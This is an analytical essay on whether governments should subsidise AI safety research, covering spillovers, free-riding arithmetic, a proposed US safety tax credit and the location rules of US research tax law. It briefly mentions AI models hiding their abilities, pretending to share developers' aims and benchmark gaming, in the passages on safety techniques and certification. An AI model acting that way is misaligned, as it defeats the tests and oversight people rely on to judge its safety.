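# National subsidies for AI safety research: cross-border benefits, location rules and trade law

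## Why one country would pay for safety research that others can use

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse, and to find ways to test them for danger. It includes training methods that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon, tools for examining what happens inside a neural network, and tests of whether a model can break into computer systems. AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do this work, and governments pay for some of it. Most of what governments fund is knowledge, which people in other countries can also use.

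A government can pay for safety research mainly through grants or research tax credits. With a grant, officials choose a project and fund it, often on conditions such as publishing the results. With a tax credit, the company chooses the project and the government takes a set share of the company's qualifying research spending off its tax bill. If the credit is refundable, the company receives cash when it owes too little tax to use it. Credits reach more firms with less paperwork for officials, but the company usually keeps control of the results. Some advocates have proposed a US tax credit for AI safety research.

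Economists call a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it a spillover. Spillovers can distort safety spending even within a single market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. A safer model lowers accident costs for every firm that uses it, but the provider receives only the part of that gain it can negotiate into its fees. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

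Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. The shortfall is probably worse for catastrophes, because most of the people at risk are not customers and pay no fees. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, looked at catastrophic risk from the leading AI developers and also found too little safety research, which he attributed to large upfront costs and considerable spillovers.

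### Global public goods

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and it is hard to exclude people from using it. National defence is the standard example. A government taxes everyone to supply it, because otherwise each citizen could free-ride by enjoying the protection while others pay for it. A global public good has the same two properties on a world scale, but there is no world government to collect the tax.

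In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) conclude that the label fits, with qualifications. Knowledge about safety largely has both properties of a public good. The computing power, money and skilled people that produce it have neither, since a researcher hired in one place is unavailable elsewhere. They also distinguish the good, a world in which AI systems are safe and controllable, from the tools that help supply it. A testing method or technical standard can be secret or patented even though everyone shares in the safety it produces.

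The paper suggests that individual countries may invest too little in safety research because advances spread across the world while their costs stay local. It makes no policy recommendations and closes with a research agenda, so it gives no figure for what any state should spend. The size of the shortfall depends on the country, for reasons that some simple arithmetic shows.

### The decision rule

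A government that counts only benefits to its own residents should keep adding money to safety research until the last dollar brings them exactly one dollar of benefit. Suppose spending x produces a worldwide benefit of B(x), one more dollar adds B′(x), and the country receives a share s of the benefit. The government then stops where s × B′(x) = 1, while the best stopping point for the world as a whole is where B′(x) = 1. Since each extra dollar normally buys less than the one before, the country stops too early, and a country with a smaller share stops even earlier.

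Suppose a $1 billion research programme would cut the chance of a $10 trillion global loss by 0.1 percentage points. The programme is worth $10 billion to the world. A country that would bear 26% of the loss gains $2.6 billion, so it comes out $1.6 billion ahead even if it pays the whole bill and every other country uses the results for nothing. A country that would bear 3% gains $0.3 billion and would lose $0.7 billion by paying alone. The break-even share is 10%, the cost divided by the world's benefit. (The United States produces roughly 26% of world output and Britain roughly 3%, though output is only a rough stand-in for exposure to an AI disaster.)

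The example treats the programme as all or nothing. Real budgets can vary in size, and then even the country that pays spends less than would be best for the world. Suppose the world's benefit is ten times the square root of spending, with both in billions of dollars, so that the first $1 billion again yields $10 billion. The last column below shows how much each country would spend if nobody else spent anything.

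| Share of the loss | Gain from the $1 billion programme | Would it pay alone? | Preferred budget on the square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the whole world) | $10 billion | Yes | $25 billion |
| 26% | $2.6 billion | Yes | $1.69 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | Breaks even | $250 million |
| 3% | $0.3 billion | No | $22.5 million |

The square root is an arbitrary choice, and a curve that flattened sooner would narrow the gap. But a country can have a strong selfish reason to fund safety research and still fund only a fifteenth of what would be best for the world.

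### When another country might pay

If a second country also bears 26% of the loss, either government could wait for the other to fund the all-or-nothing programme. A government that pays gains a net $1.6 billion whatever the other does. One that waits gains $2.6 billion if the other pays and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting therefore has the higher expected gain if the government sees more than a 1.6/2.6, or about 62%, chance that the other will pay. At a 15% share of the loss, the threshold drops to one in three, so countries with less at stake are more inclined to wait.

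If each government decides at random with exactly those odds, there is about a 15% chance that neither funds a programme worth ten times its cost. There is also a 38% chance that both fund it, and the second billion may buy very little.

Blomquist and colleagues describe the problem between rival states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does. That description fits the 3% country, but it fits the 26% country only if its government also fears losing ground to a rival that spends the same money on more powerful AI. Without that fear, the 26% country would rather pay than see the work left undone, but it has to work out whether the research would get done without its money.

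Small countries can sometimes justify the $1 billion programme by funding it together, which is the basic case for joint research funds. Four countries with a 3% share each would gain $1.2 billion in total, so each could pay $250 million and gain $300 million. If one left, the other three would gain only $0.9 billion, less than the programme costs, and the deal would collapse. This gives every member a reason to stay. A fifth member would remove that reason, because any one of the five could then leave and hope that the others carried on.

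On the square-root curve, once the 26% country has spent its $1.69 billion, one more dollar would still bring the world about $3.85, but the 3% country would get less than 12 cents of that. So the 3% country spends nothing, though it would have spent $22.5 million on its own. The economist Mancur Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small", a phrase he repeated in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008).

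Olson had worked out the idea four decades earlier with Richard Zeckhauser. Their *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) assumes that nations act in their own interest and that an alliance produces something all its members share. It follows that the alliance as a whole spends too little and that its larger members pay more than their proportional share. Olson and Zeckhauser supported both results with figures from NATO and the United Nations. Zeckhauser later found the same uneven burden in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep production cuts to hold up a price that benefited every member.

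*Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) gathers evidence against the argument and holds that, more than twenty years on, it was still unclear what calling America's allies "free riders" meant. Later models of alliances also allow for spending that gives a country private benefits along with the shared good, and countries then pay more than the simple model predicts. Safety research plausibly gives the country that funds it such benefits, including trained researchers and officials who can judge a company's test results for themselves. These are reasons for the 3% country to spend something even when a larger one is already paying.

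### A technique, its adoption and a stock of tests

Many global public goods depend on more than the total amount of money spent, although the example so far has assumed otherwise. The economist Scott Barrett explained why in an essay for Resources, *why we need to focus on global public goods*, written just after the 2007 Bali climate conference. If a massive asteroid were heading for Earth, a single best effort would be enough, and Barrett was confident that some country would pay for it alone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had failed to contain it, the work done everywhere else would not have been enough. Climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, and Barrett thought it the hardest of these goods to supply.

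A new safety technique seems closest to the asteroid example. If one group finds a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, nobody needs to find it again. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, put the technical problems of AI safety in this class and expected governments to make a substantial attempt to solve them, provided they were not racing one another. He put avoiding such a race in another of Barrett's classes, goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. Blomquist and colleagues likewise suggest concentrating resources on a few central problems where a breakthrough could help everyone.

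The asteroid comparison somewhat overstates how likely one country is to pay for AI safety research. Astronomers can agree on an asteroid's path, and everyone would know whether the deflection had worked. But researchers disagree about how large the danger from AI is, and nobody knows beforehand which line of work will succeed. It may take ten failed programmes to get the one best effort, and Barrett's confidence that a single country will pay weakens as success becomes less likely.

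Adopting safety techniques is more like eradicating smallpox, in that success depends on the weakest link. A technique that nine developers use gives limited protection against the tenth, if the tenth can build something dangerous enough. The problem is sharpest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones and notes that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. The weakest-link comparison is too strict for everyday harms such as fraud, because each developer that adopts a safeguard removes some of the harm. It is about right for a catastrophe that a single system could cause. Subsidising research in one country does not by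 itself ensure that the least safe developer, in whatever country, adopts the results.

Evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, depend on the sum of countries' efforts. Tests become less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers learn to game benchmarks, which stop being informative once models score near the top. The world also needs tests in many languages and for many kinds of danger, from cyberattacks to harm to vulnerable users. Every country's contribution helps but none is enough alone, so free-riding is the most severe here. If Barrett's scheme is a guide, a national treasury has the strongest self-interested reason to fund a technique and a weaker one to keep maintaining a shared stock of tests.

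### Why foreign use can protect the payer

Governments usually have mixed feelings about foreigners using the research they subsidise. If a government helps its carmakers develop a better battery and a foreign competitor copies it, consumers everywhere may gain, but the subsidised firms lose part of their lead. Governments often attach conditions to research money for this reason.

A country can benefit when others use its safety research, because AI accidents can cross borders. Bengio and colleagues point out that misuse or malfunction in one place can do harm anywhere, and that a few prominent incidents can turn the public against a technology even in countries where nothing went wrong. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete fiercely over aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. They call such research an "area of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors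 can share without much weakening their own position.

Suppose that in the worked example, 40% of the $2.6 billion the large country stands to gain comes from preventing accidents with systems built at home and 60% from preventing accidents with systems built abroad. If the country keeps the new method to itself, it gains $1.04 billion and barely covers its costs. If every foreign developer uses the method too, the country gains the full $2.6 billion. Foreign use then supplies more than half of the country's return, whereas under a battery subsidy it would be considered leakage. The 40/60 split is invented, but any country that does not build all the dangerous systems itself benefits from foreign use, and a country that builds none of them gets its whole return from adoption abroad.

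### Where the argument weakens

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues list research that seems reasonably separable from capability work, such as incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content. They also list research that is hard to separate, including technical alignment research (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and reliability improvements that also raise performance. Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings could help both overseers and engineers who want to build stronger systems. A government that publishes such results may give a rival the advantage it worries about. The overlap also tempts companies to describe ordinary product development as safety research, which matters when a tax credit depends on the description.

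In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a regulator that fixes, before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, how much computing power a leading lab must give to it. In the cases Gan tested, committing early had little downside unless safety work also sped up capability. With that overlap, the regulator could no longer be sure how large the downside of a given commitment would be.

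Other findings are dangerous to share for a different reason, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon may reveal what a weapon-builder needs to know. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) singles out such evaluations as an area where cooperation could leak information relevant to national security. The Boeing and Airbus analogy does not apply to this work, and a government may fund it knowing that, at most, close allies will see the results.

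Companies may also keep results secret. Blomquist and colleagues expect most safety knowledge to spread eventually, partly because AI researchers often post papers and code openly. They also warn that calling safety a global public good could lead companies to do less of the research, because they would expect to have to give their findings away. Requiring grant recipients to publish addresses secrecy directly but puts off firms that want to keep their findings to themselves. With a tax credit, the state may pay for knowledge that the company never shares. That knowledge still protects users of the company's products, but the benefit is far smaller than assumed in the calculation above.

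Publishing a safety method does not ensure that developers will use it. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods but lacked incentives and accountability. Countries that mostly import AI may also suspect that safety requirements will slow their own development, as poorer countries did with limits on carbon emissions. If only half of the foreign developers in the example adopt the method, and they account for half of the foreign risk, the large country's gain falls from $2.6 billion to $1.82 billion, which is still enough for it to fund the research. A country with a 12% share would have funded the research under full adoption, but would now gain only $0.84 billion and refuse.

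Of these objections, slow adoption seems the most damaging to the case from self-interest, because it reduces the part of the return that sets safety apart from other research. A government should therefore probably count money spent on getting methods into use abroad as part of the same investment.

### What national estimates say

This argument depends on the size of the benefits, and the $10 trillion loss and 0.1-point reduction above were assumptions. Two published estimates try to improve on them. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies the cost-benefit method that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics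 and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade.

They then consider a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They judge that it would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Five-ninths of the world's population would die in such a catastrophe, so a cut of 0.1 points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, which exceeds the package's cost. The calculation counts only American lives, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

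Shulman and Thornley chose conservative values for most of these numbers. They think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, the department's standard value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The weak point is the assumed risk reduction, which they argue is modest but do not derive from evidence about particular programmes. At their cautious valuation, the benefits to the United States alone would justify $10 billion of AI safety work if it cut the risk of catastrophe by only about one chance in 65,000.

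As in the worked example, country size matters. For a country with a fifth of the American population and the same value per life, the cautious benefit of the whole package drops to about $129 billion, so the country acting alone would not pay $400 billion for it. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point with a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points. On the cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth it for a coalition that splits the bill.

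The second estimate is much larger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, began from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the average person's yearly share of GDP. Jones built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, s, then satisfies

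s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% rise in spending, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. With values Jones considers low for effectiveness (0.01), the risk (1%) and remaining life (180), the product is 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk would be justified.

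Jones's fuller baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. It also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. The optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The optimal budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. All of these figures leave out future generations.

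The figure for effectiveness is also an assumption, and there is little outside evidence to check it against. In a loosely comparable scenario from Gan, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. That is a reduction of about a third or somewhat more, close to the third in Jones's baseline. But Gan's scenario also rests on judgments about risk, so the similarity shows only that the two sets of guesses are compatible. Jones's total of 15.8% of GDP also covers anything that lowers the risk, and research alone could hardly absorb that much.

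Jones's model has one decision-maker, who pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit, so nobody in it can free-ride. The same equations imply much less spending by one country acting alone. If the baseline describes the world economy, a country with 26% of world income would do best to spend about 2.5% of its own GDP. That is still an enormous sum, but it is only about a twenty-fifth of the amount the world as a whole would choose. A country with less than about 24% of world income would spend nothing. At market exchange rates, only the United States is above that cut-off, and only narrowly. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cut-off falls to about 12%, and China would have reason to pay as well.

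## A US tax credit for AI safety research, and where the work must be done

If those estimates are roughly right, the United States has more reason than any other country to pay for safety research on its own. An advocacy group and a pair of law professors have each proposed a tax credit for companies that do the research. The advocacy group's plan has no rule about where the work must be done. Existing US tax law has strict location rules, and Congress would probably base any new credit on them.

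### The two proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, released its plan in March 2025 and sought to have Republicans include it in that year's main tax and spending bill. Axios noted at the time that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules but might accept a financial incentive.

The terms are in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo. A company would receive a credit of 25% of its spending on qualifying research. The memo lists eight areas, including alignment, protection against attacks, and methods for explaining what a model is doing. It also lists data privacy, bias and AI governance, so the credit would cover more than safety research in the sense used here. To claim it, a company would have to do three things:

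- spend more on this research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them;
- keep a public policy on how it assesses and controls the risks of its models.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

The memo does not limit the credit to research done in the United States, and neither does *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's longer explanation of the plan for the same group. Read literally, the plan would let an American company claim the credit for a team in London or Toronto. Congress seems unlikely to leave it that way. The group wants the credit to complement the existing research incentives, and anyone drafting a bill would be tempted to borrow the definitions used in those incentives, which exclude foreign work.

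The second proposal comes from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026). They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. A tax credit would make safety research more profitable without making other research less so. It would therefore avoid an objection to rules that force companies to spend more on safety, which is that they handicap American firms against Chinese ones. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also give tax breaks to buyers of secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

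The tax scholar Doron Narotzki reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, which had harsher penalties. As Narotzki describes it, a company would pay a tax surcharge if it deployed a system that caused foreseeable harm, and would return earlier credits if its system later failed badly. The money would go to independent safety research and better benchmarks. Narotzki notes that companies might move to countries with laxer rules to escape the penalties.

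Neither the article's abstract nor a later essay in which Arbel summarises the scheme gives a rule on foreign research. The closest thing to a clue is the scheme's model, the orphan drug credit, which has subsidised tests of treatments for rare diseases since 1983. Under the U.S. Code, a company cannot claim that credit for clinical testing abroad unless it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the United States has too few patients for the test. A safety credit copied from this model would start with the same restriction on foreign work.

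Neither credit appears to have become law by December 2026, and there is no sign that a member of Congress had introduced one. The tax and spending bill that Americans for Responsible Innovation had hoped to use became law on 4 July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The law changed the tax treatment of research in general but did not create a safety credit.

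Members of Congress have proposed tax credits for AI and money for AI safety, but apparently no bill combines the two. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists a bill that would give employers a 30% credit for training staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee. Another bill, which went to a House committee in December 2025 according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant programme for safe AI models and research.

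### What the 25% credit would be worth

Haykel illustrates the plan with a fictional AI developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel correctly calculates a quarter of that spending as $10 million, but then describes the $10 million as the portion of Matrix's income that becomes exempt from tax. An exemption is worth far less than a credit of the same amount.

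At the US corporate rate of 21%, Matrix would normally owe $210 million. A true credit of $10 million would reduce its tax to $200 million. If $10 million of income were exempt instead, Matrix would pay 21% on $990 million, or $207.9 million, and save only $2.1 million. The subsidy would then be 5.25% of the research spending instead of 25%. The group probably wants a true credit, since the term "credit" is used throughout the memo, and the calculations below assume one.

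The condition that spending must rise is even more open to interpretation. In the example, Matrix gets 25% of the whole $40 million. If it spent $39 million the year before, it would receive $10 million for adding $1 million, but if it spent $41 million, it would receive nothing. If the 25% applied only to the increase, adding $1 million would earn it $250,000. The existing US research credit avoids the sudden drop by paying only for spending above a benchmark, and a safety credit could do the same at a higher rate.

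The benefit also depends on whether the company makes a profit. An exemption doesn't help a developer with no taxable income, and an ordinary credit is no use until the developer owes tax. Haykel suggests that developers operating at a loss could receive the credit in cash or sell it to another company. Otherwise, the plan would favour established technology companies over younger AI developers that are still losing money.

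### What existing law does for research

US companies already receive two large tax breaks for research of any kind, a credit and a deduction. In 2021 the deduction saved corporations $69 billion and the credit more than $32 billion, according to Cowx's *Bad breaks*.

The credit comes from section 41 of the tax code and is worth between 11.1% and 15.8% of qualifying spending above a benchmark. Section 41 excludes research done outside the United States, Puerto Rico and other US possessions. An old regulation, the eCFR's *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, gives the example of a scientist who works partly in an American laboratory and partly at a test station in Antarctica, whose employer can generally count only the wages for the American part. The current regulations, whose headings FindLaw reproduces, also divide wages and research contract costs between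 work at home and work abroad.

Congress added a second barrier in 2025. Levy and Christenson (2025) explain in *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After the OBBBA* that research now qualifies for the credit only if its costs also count as domestic under section 174A, the new provision on deductions. Removing section 41's older exclusion of foreign research would therefore no longer be enough to make that research eligible.

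Some of the work on the advocacy group's list would not qualify for the existing credit even if it took place in California. The regulations exclude research in the social sciences, for example, which probably rules out some work on AI governance. Section 41 also does not require a company to publish anything.

A deduction lowers the income on which a company pays tax. From 1954 until 2021, companies could deduct research costs in the year they paid them. A 2017 law required them, from 2022, to spread domestic costs over five years and foreign costs over fifteen. The 2025 law reversed this for domestic research only. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) quotes section 174A: "there shall be allowed as a deduction any domestic research or experimental expenditures". Under section 174, the U.S. Code's *Amortization of research and experimental expenditures*,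 companies must still spread foreign costs over fifteen years, starting from the middle of the year in which they pay them.

Congress could have treated domestic and foreign research alike. The *American Innovation and R&D Competitiveness Act of 2025*, as summarised by Congress.wiki, would have made immediate deduction the default for foreign research as well. Ashraf and Cole, in *The Hidden Costs of Foreign R&D Amortization*, suggest that lawmakers may have wanted to limit the cost to the budget and bring research back to the United States.

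### San Francisco and London

If a profitable American company spends $100 million on a safety project and the team works in San Francisco, the company deducts the whole amount in the first year and saves 21% of it, or $21 million, in tax.

If the team works in London, the company can deduct one-fifteenth of the cost, about $6.67 million, for each full year. In the first year it can deduct only half of that, $3.33 million, because the 15 years start at the year's midpoint. This saves it $0.7 million in tax. The company still saves $21 million in total, but the last of it arrives in the sixteenth tax year. The table shows the effect of the delay if the company discounts future savings at 7% a year.

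| $100 million of research, before any credit | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in the first year | $100 million | $3.33 million |
| Tax saved in the first year | $21 million | $0.7 million |
| Tax saved in total | $21 million | $21 million |
| Present value of the tax saved | $21 million | $13.2 million |
| Cost after tax, at present value | $79 million | $86.8 million |

The London project costs about 10% more after tax. At a 3% discount rate, the difference is about 5%. For most research managers, the gap is smaller than the first-year figures suggest, though a company short of cash may care more about the first year.

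The existing research credit widens the gap. The lower-rate version covers spending above a benchmark, which is half of the company's average qualifying spending over the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year in San Francisco, all of it qualifying, would get about 11.1% of $50 million, or $5.5 million. This figure is the smaller credit that, as Morgan Lewis explains, a company must accept if it doesn't subtract the credit from its deduction. The same spending in London earns no credit, so San Francisco's total advantage is about $13.3 million.

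A new 25% safety credit would give the $100 million San Francisco project another $25 million if the company could claim it on top of the existing credits. The gap would stay at $13.3 million if the new credit ignored location, but would grow to about $38 million if only domestic research qualified. A domestic-only rule in the safety credit would thus add nearly twice as much to the gap as all the existing location rules combined.

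Companies seem to respond to the timing of deductions. When the five-year rule for domestic research took effect in 2022, the most research-intensive public companies in a study by Cowx and two co-authors cut their research by 11.6% in the first year. The study covered domestic research, so it is not direct evidence about moving work between countries. Still, a 15-year delay is a heavier burden than the five-year rule that produced those cuts.

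Dividing research costs differently within a multinational does not help much while the American parent company still bears the cost. Cozen O'Connor's *Critical Tax Issues for U.S. Parents with Israeli R&D Subsidiaries* considers a parent that bears 70% of the cost of research in Israel and shares the rights to the results with its subsidiary. The parent must still spread the deduction for its 70% over 15 years. A foreign subsidiary that pays for the work itself may be able to claim local tax relief instead, so a multinational has some choice about where to claim.

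### When the researchers and the computers are in different countries

Safety research on large models needs a great deal of computing power, which companies often rent from cloud providers. Section 41 lets a company count payments for "the right to use computers in the conduct of qualified research" toward the research credit (quoted in Swanson Reed's *Strategic Analysis of Computer Rental Costs as Qualified Research Expenses*). According to Swanson Reed, which advises companies on research credits, someone else must own and operate the computers, the computers must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be their primary user.

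The last condition could be a problem for a leading AI developer that reserves an entire cluster of chips for itself. A developer that buys its own chips cannot count the purchase as rent. A safety credit with the same rules might therefore fail to cover much of the cost of safety research. The advocacy group's main example of neglect also concerns computing. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, puts the share the team received at 1% to 2%.

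The law is unsettled when the researchers are in San Francisco and the rented servers are in Norway. No official ruling seems to exist. Compute Law Blog, an unsigned website and a weak authority, says that only the researchers' location counts. That reading is natural because people conduct research and computers are their tools. But the IRS could argue that the training run is itself the experiment and takes place in Norway, just as a drug trial in a Norwegian hospital would. The blog's reading also becomes harder to apply if AI systems design and run many of the experiments.

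Suppose $30 million of the $100 million project pays for staff in San Francisco and $70 million for computing in Norway. If the researchers' location determines where the research takes place, the company saves $21 million in the first year. If the computing counts as foreign research, it saves about $6.8 million. A bill creating a safety credit could settle this in one sentence, and it should, because computing may well be the larger part of the claim.

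### Should a safety credit require domestic work?

Lawyers call a rule like the one in section 41 a domestic-performance requirement, because a company earns the subsidy only for research it carries out in the subsidising country. The obvious argument for such a rule is that it keeps the salaries and much of the expertise at home. A researcher who learns to test models at a company in California may later work for a federal agency or teach at an American university. These national benefits can persuade a country to pay for research that benefits the whole world.

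Work done in the United States is also easier to audit. The IRS can compare a claim with American payroll records and interview the staff, whereas for a team abroad it may need help from a foreign tax authority. Cowx notes that the IRS already has great difficulty auditing research credits, and that the risk of IRS scrutiny discourages companies from claiming them.

I give the audit argument less weight than its supporters might, because finding out where a team works is the easy part of the audit.

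The hard part is deciding whether the work is safety research. A company could take $100 million of reliability work it already planned to do, call it safety research and claim a $25 million credit. It could do this as easily in San Francisco as in London. Relabelling the work would also make the company appear to meet the advocacy group's requirement that safety spending rise.

Arbel thinks that companies would gain little from gaming the credit, because they already spend so much on making AI more capable that diverting a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense. Exposure would also hurt their reputation. That is a fair answer to the worry that companies would divert the money, but they could still claim the credit for capability work they already do by relabelling it as safety research. The audits and outside attestation that Arbel and Eyal-Cohen also propose would do more to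 prevent this than a location rule.

The main drawback of a domestic-performance requirement is that it can steer money away from the best team. For example, a company might have a $10 million project that it could give to a team in San Francisco or one in London. The San Francisco team has a 5% chance of finding a method worth $200 million to the company, and the London team has a 6% chance. With no subsidy, and leaving aside existing tax rules, the company would expect to break even with the San Francisco team and make a $2 million profit with the London team, so it would choose London.

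A 25% credit for domestic work raises the expected profit from doing the project in San Francisco to $2.5 million, so the company moves it there from London. If the method would also be worth $1 billion to the American public, the one-percentage-point lower chance of success costs Americans $10 million in expected protection. To offset that loss, the jobs and skills gained would have to be worth $10 million, as much as the project's entire cost. A credit open to both teams would keep the project in London, but the Treasury would pay $2.5 million for work the company would have done anyway.

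These numbers are invented. The location requirement harms the public very little where the American team is just as good. It does the most harm in the search for new techniques, where one success is enough for everyone and a slightly better team can matter more than several extra teams.

Ashraf and Cole, writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argue more broadly against penalising foreign research because it usually adds to research at home, for instance when a company adapts an American product to another language or buys a foreign team and expands its work. The 15-year rule also makes a foreign research firm worth less to an American buyer than to a rival from a country that allows immediate deduction. Their evidence concerns multinational companies in general, and one study they quote says only that research abroad "may create" complementary abilities. But the examples apply fairly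 well to AI safety, which needs tests in many languages.

The orphan drug credit, which covers foreign testing when there are too few American patients, suggests a compromise. Congress could make a similar exception for safety work that a company cannot do well in the United States, such as testing a chatbot with native speakers of a language that few Americans speak. It could keep a strict location rule for work that is dangerous to share, such as tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Trade law is generally less restrictive of conditions on where work takes place than of conditions that favour domestic goods.

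### What the publication duty changes

If the tax credit required researchers to work in the United States and publish their findings, the country would keep the jobs while developers everywhere could use the results, which would also protect Americans from accidents with foreign systems. The location rule would still exclude the London team.

But companies could decline the credit. A company that spends $40 million on research would publish its findings in return for a $10 million credit only if keeping them secret were worth less than that. If the subsidy were an exemption worth $2.1 million, the company would publish only findings whose secrecy was worth less than $2.1 million. So whether the subsidy is a credit or an exemption also affects how much the public would learn.

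The memo does not make clear whether a company could claim the credit for only some of its projects. If so, a company would have reason to claim for projects whose findings it was happy to share and keep its most valuable findings to itself. Requiring a company to include all its safety research would prevent this, but might deter some companies from claiming at all.

Someone would also have to check the redactions. Haykel leaves the standards for publication to the agencies that would run the scheme. A company might remove a passage to keep it from attackers or from competitors, and a tax inspector is poorly placed to tell which. Narotzki similarly worries that, under Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal, tax authorities may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI.

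Arbel suggests using patents to reward companies that share their safety methods. A company with a new method would have to license it to competitors on fair terms and at a modest royalty, so the method could spread while the company earned something from it. This may suit a company that would refuse to publish for a tax credit alone. It would help less with methods that are hard to patent, and even a modest royalty gives the least careful developers another reason not to adopt a method.

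### A credit for buyers

Arbel also proposes a subsidy that does not depend on where the research takes place. Businesses and individuals would pay less tax if they bought an AI service that had passed a rigorous safety certification. His example is a credit of 10% per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually charge. A business that spent $1 million a year on a certified service would get $100,000 back, and a seller without the certificate would have to cut its price by 10% to compete.

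The credit would also influence foreign companies, because they could earn the certificate too. Arbel compares it to American tax breaks for energy-efficient products, which he says led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign their products. A foreign developer with $500 million of sales to American customers would have to give up $50 million a year to match the discount, so it would have good reason to spend up to about that much on certification. The incentive would be $500,000 for a developer with $5 million of American sales, and zero for one with no American sales.

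The proposal therefore addresses adoption, which a research credit does little to ensure. But it is weakest where adoption matters most, among people who download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. They buy no tokens, so they have no discount to lose by choosing an unsafe model.

The credit could also be expensive. If American customers spent $50 billion a year on certified services, it would cost $5 billion, enough to pay a 25% credit on $20 billion of safety research. Much of the money would go to customers who would have chosen a certified service anyway. If every major seller qualified, none would gain an advantage, and the credit would only make AI cheaper to use.

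Narotzki mentions standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, or the International Organization for Standardization as a possible basis for the certificate. Arbel would have certifiers check, among other things, that a system resists manipulation and does not merely pretend to share its developers' aims. He accepts that a complete set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. He also notes that many current safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's capability. A certificate based on those would favour the most capable systems whether or not they were safe, so a government that wanted to subsidise buyers would probably have to pay for better tests first.

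## How a multinational AI company can move a research claim: the UK credit and Google DeepMind

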